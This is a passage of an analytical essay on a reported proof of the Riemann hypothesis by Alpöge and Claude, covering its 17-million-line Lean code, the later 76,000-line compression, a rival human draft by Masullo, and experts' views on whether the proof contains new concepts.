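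Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* summarizes a later analysis by Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, who explains the core argument in 15 steps. The proof links the primes to elliptic curves and theta functions, and one central idea is to construct objects that must be highly divisible but cannot be large. In a much simpler case, a whole number that is divisible by $2^{20}$ and lies between minus one million and one million must be zero, because $2^{20}$ is 1,048,576. Stepanov's argument has the same form, but uses repeated roots instead of divisibility and degree instead of size.

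Accounts of Alpöge's four-page note disagree about who had the main idea. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) says the note credits Claude with using theta lifts to imitate multiplicity. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* says Alpöge found this substitute for multiplicity and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. If the second account is right, the strongest candidate for a new concept came partly from a person. According to Freedom Bunker, Alpöge did write that he had steered the work toward the right setting and that Claude had far outpaced him near the end.

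Alpöge admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) mentions higher-rank automorphic forms in particular. But this is an established field with its own specialists. Claude used it better than Alpöge could, which shows a breadth that the speed-only view already allows.

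It is also unclear how far Claude would have got alone. The mathematician Steven Strogatz, quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". The summer failure suggests that the human contribution mattered, though Claude may have improved by November. Anthropic listed approaches through a "theta tower" and Iwasawa theory among the summer's dead ends, and both theta lifts and Iwasawa theory appear in the November proof. They may play quite different roles there, but Claude knew of these tools in August and did not find the combination that worked.

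### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code, about 17 million lines in more than 175,000 files, with almost no explanatory comments. Lean's kernel, a small program that applies fixed logical rules, accepted every step, as did several independently written kernels. Volunteers also confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis and adds no assumptions beyond Lean's usual axioms. On November 21 the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main library of mathematics, declared "full confidence" in the proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to check it, said mathematicians knew it was correct, but "we just don't know what the proof is".

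The note also mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that Alpöge soon called this figure a joke and said the Lean code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles".

Volunteers at first had little success shortening the code. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that deleting everything the final theorem did not use would have removed only about 8%, and that the reduced version never compiled. But the volunteers did learn that the final argument took up just 6.6% of the code, and that most of the rest built tools, many of them established theories that nobody had yet put into Lean.

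On November 25 Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released two rewritten versions. One, meant for readers, has about 300,000 lines. The other has about 76,000, a reduction of more than 99.5% from the original. If the 6.6% refers to lines, the original's final argument alone had more than a million, making it about 15 times as long as the whole compact proof. Most of the original length clearly came from how Claude had written the proof.

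Explanations in ordinary mathematical language are still long. The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki has produced one of 1,155 pages, and another project has published one of 1,687. AI did much of the writing, and nobody has yet reviewed either in full. Rubinstein wrote a shorter account with help from three AI systems, but its 265-page second version still lacked proofs of several intermediate results, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Jay estimates that a readable version of the compact proof would take under 1,300 pages, but that calculation uses the figure of 250,000 pages, which Alpöge had made up as a joke.

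### What experts think is new

Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof. At first glance, he thought the proof by Alpöge and Claude used "completely different ingredients". That proof uses theta lifts and Iwasawa theory, which are unusual in work on the zeros of the zeta function but already familiar elsewhere in number theory.

Shortly after the announcement, Maynard said it was too early to say how much of the proof was theory building and how much used existing techniques, though it seemed to use "an awful lot of mathematics". By early December, Defector reported that at least some Fields medalists were starting to understand the argument, but I have not found a detailed expert assessment of whether its concepts are new.

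Alpöge gives some support to the view that no grand new theory was necessary. A few days after the announcement, he argued that the Riemann hypothesis "should be easy" and that any real difficulty comes from how mathematicians currently approach it. He expects most of his argument to become unnecessary once someone finds a simpler route. But theory building often consists of finding an approach that makes a hard problem easy, so he may also be describing a theory that nobody has written yet.

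Many mathematicians care more about that theory than about whether the hypothesis is true, which they had long assumed. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Frank Calegari defended Alpöge, according to Hindustan Times. He wrote, "Now the work on RH can begin," and compared the discovery to taking the right volume from a library that holds every possible book.

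Defector raises the longer-term worry that mathematics could lose a source of theory if AI solves conjectures first. People who struggle with a conjecture develop a sense of which techniques are promising and formulate new conjectures. Lamzouri's work is a counterexample, because an AI result gave him both a method and new questions, but it is only one case, and he was already an expert in the field.

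### Masullo's other route

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil released a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on the generalized hypothesis without AI for almost 12 years. Masullo's former doctoral adviser, Conrad, said the approach was completely different from Alpöge's and had no major gaps. Masullo aims to derive the position of the zeros from a formula that links them to arithmetic data, and to cover a broader family of functions than Alpöge and Claude did.

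The draft is not yet a proof. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* points out that page 522 still contains a note to state and prove the main theorems about the zeros. Within about eight hours of releasing the draft, Vakil added that several people had found problems in the argument with the help of AI. Masullo had planned another year of work and said the paper was not ready for anyone to see.

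If Masullo's route works, no single concept was necessary for proving the hypothesis. One proof might depend on theta lifts and the other might not use them at all, just as Stepanov's proof did not use Weil's theory. A defender of the speed-only view could then say that a person was about to prove the same theorem and the AI only proved it sooner.

This would be a weaker argument than it sounds, because the test for the speed-only view does not allow new concepts, and 12 years is enough time to invent them. A finished proof by Masullo would support the view only if it also relied on existing concepts. If both proofs needed new concepts, the problem would have required building a theory, even though more than one theory would have worked.

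### What the length could hide

The proof's length has at least three possible explanations, and each predicts something different about what happens when people shorten and teach it:

| Reason for the length | When people shorten the proof | When experts study it |
|---|---|---|
| Many familiar steps | The tools that remain are already in the literature | Specialists can follow each part without learning a new idea |
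| New concepts, badly explained | A new definition replaces many pages | Experts learn to use the definition in other problems |
| Concepts people cannot learn | The code may shrink, but explanations do not get clearer | Experts can check each step but cannot predict or reuse the ideas |

Shortening a proof cannot settle the question by itself, because removing repetition can save as much space as finding a new concept. Suppose a proof has 20 lemmas (intermediate results), each of which uses the one before it twice. Writing out every lemma in full each time it is used would take 1,048,575 small proofs. Referring back to earlier lemmas reduces that to 20 without adding any new ideas.

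Examining the definitions in the compact proof would be more informative. Researchers could replace one definition at a time with its full meaning and measure how much longer the proof becomes. If a definition saves a lot of space and specialists can't find it in earlier work, it is probably a new concept. The chain of theta lifts is the obvious one to try first. Its parts are old, but using a long chain of them as a substitute for multiplicity may be new.

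Someone could then test whether people can learn the chain, as researchers did with AlphaZero's chess concepts. One group of number theorists would study the chain, another would study only the established tools, and both would then try to extend the proof to other functions. If only the first group succeeded, the chain would be a teachable new concept. If both did equally well, the established tools were probably enough.

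Axiom Math, an AI company, announced one such extension on November 29, nine days after the original proof. It covers the zeta functions of certain number fields and relies on three assumptions intended to match published theorems. The method can evidently be reused, but reuse would show that people have learned the idea only if they can apply it without an AI doing the work.

Rubinstein's 15 steps make it unlikely that the central argument is beyond human understanding, though some of the details could be. WIRED Japan's *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している* reports that Abhishek Saha, a mathematician at Queen Mary University of London, expects that the community can produce a readable proof of under 10,000 pages, and perhaps under 1,000. If experts still found parts of it baffling after a few months, that would be weak evidence that it contains concepts humans can't be taught, because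 they might need years of study or a better explanation, like the one Lamzouri found for the August result.
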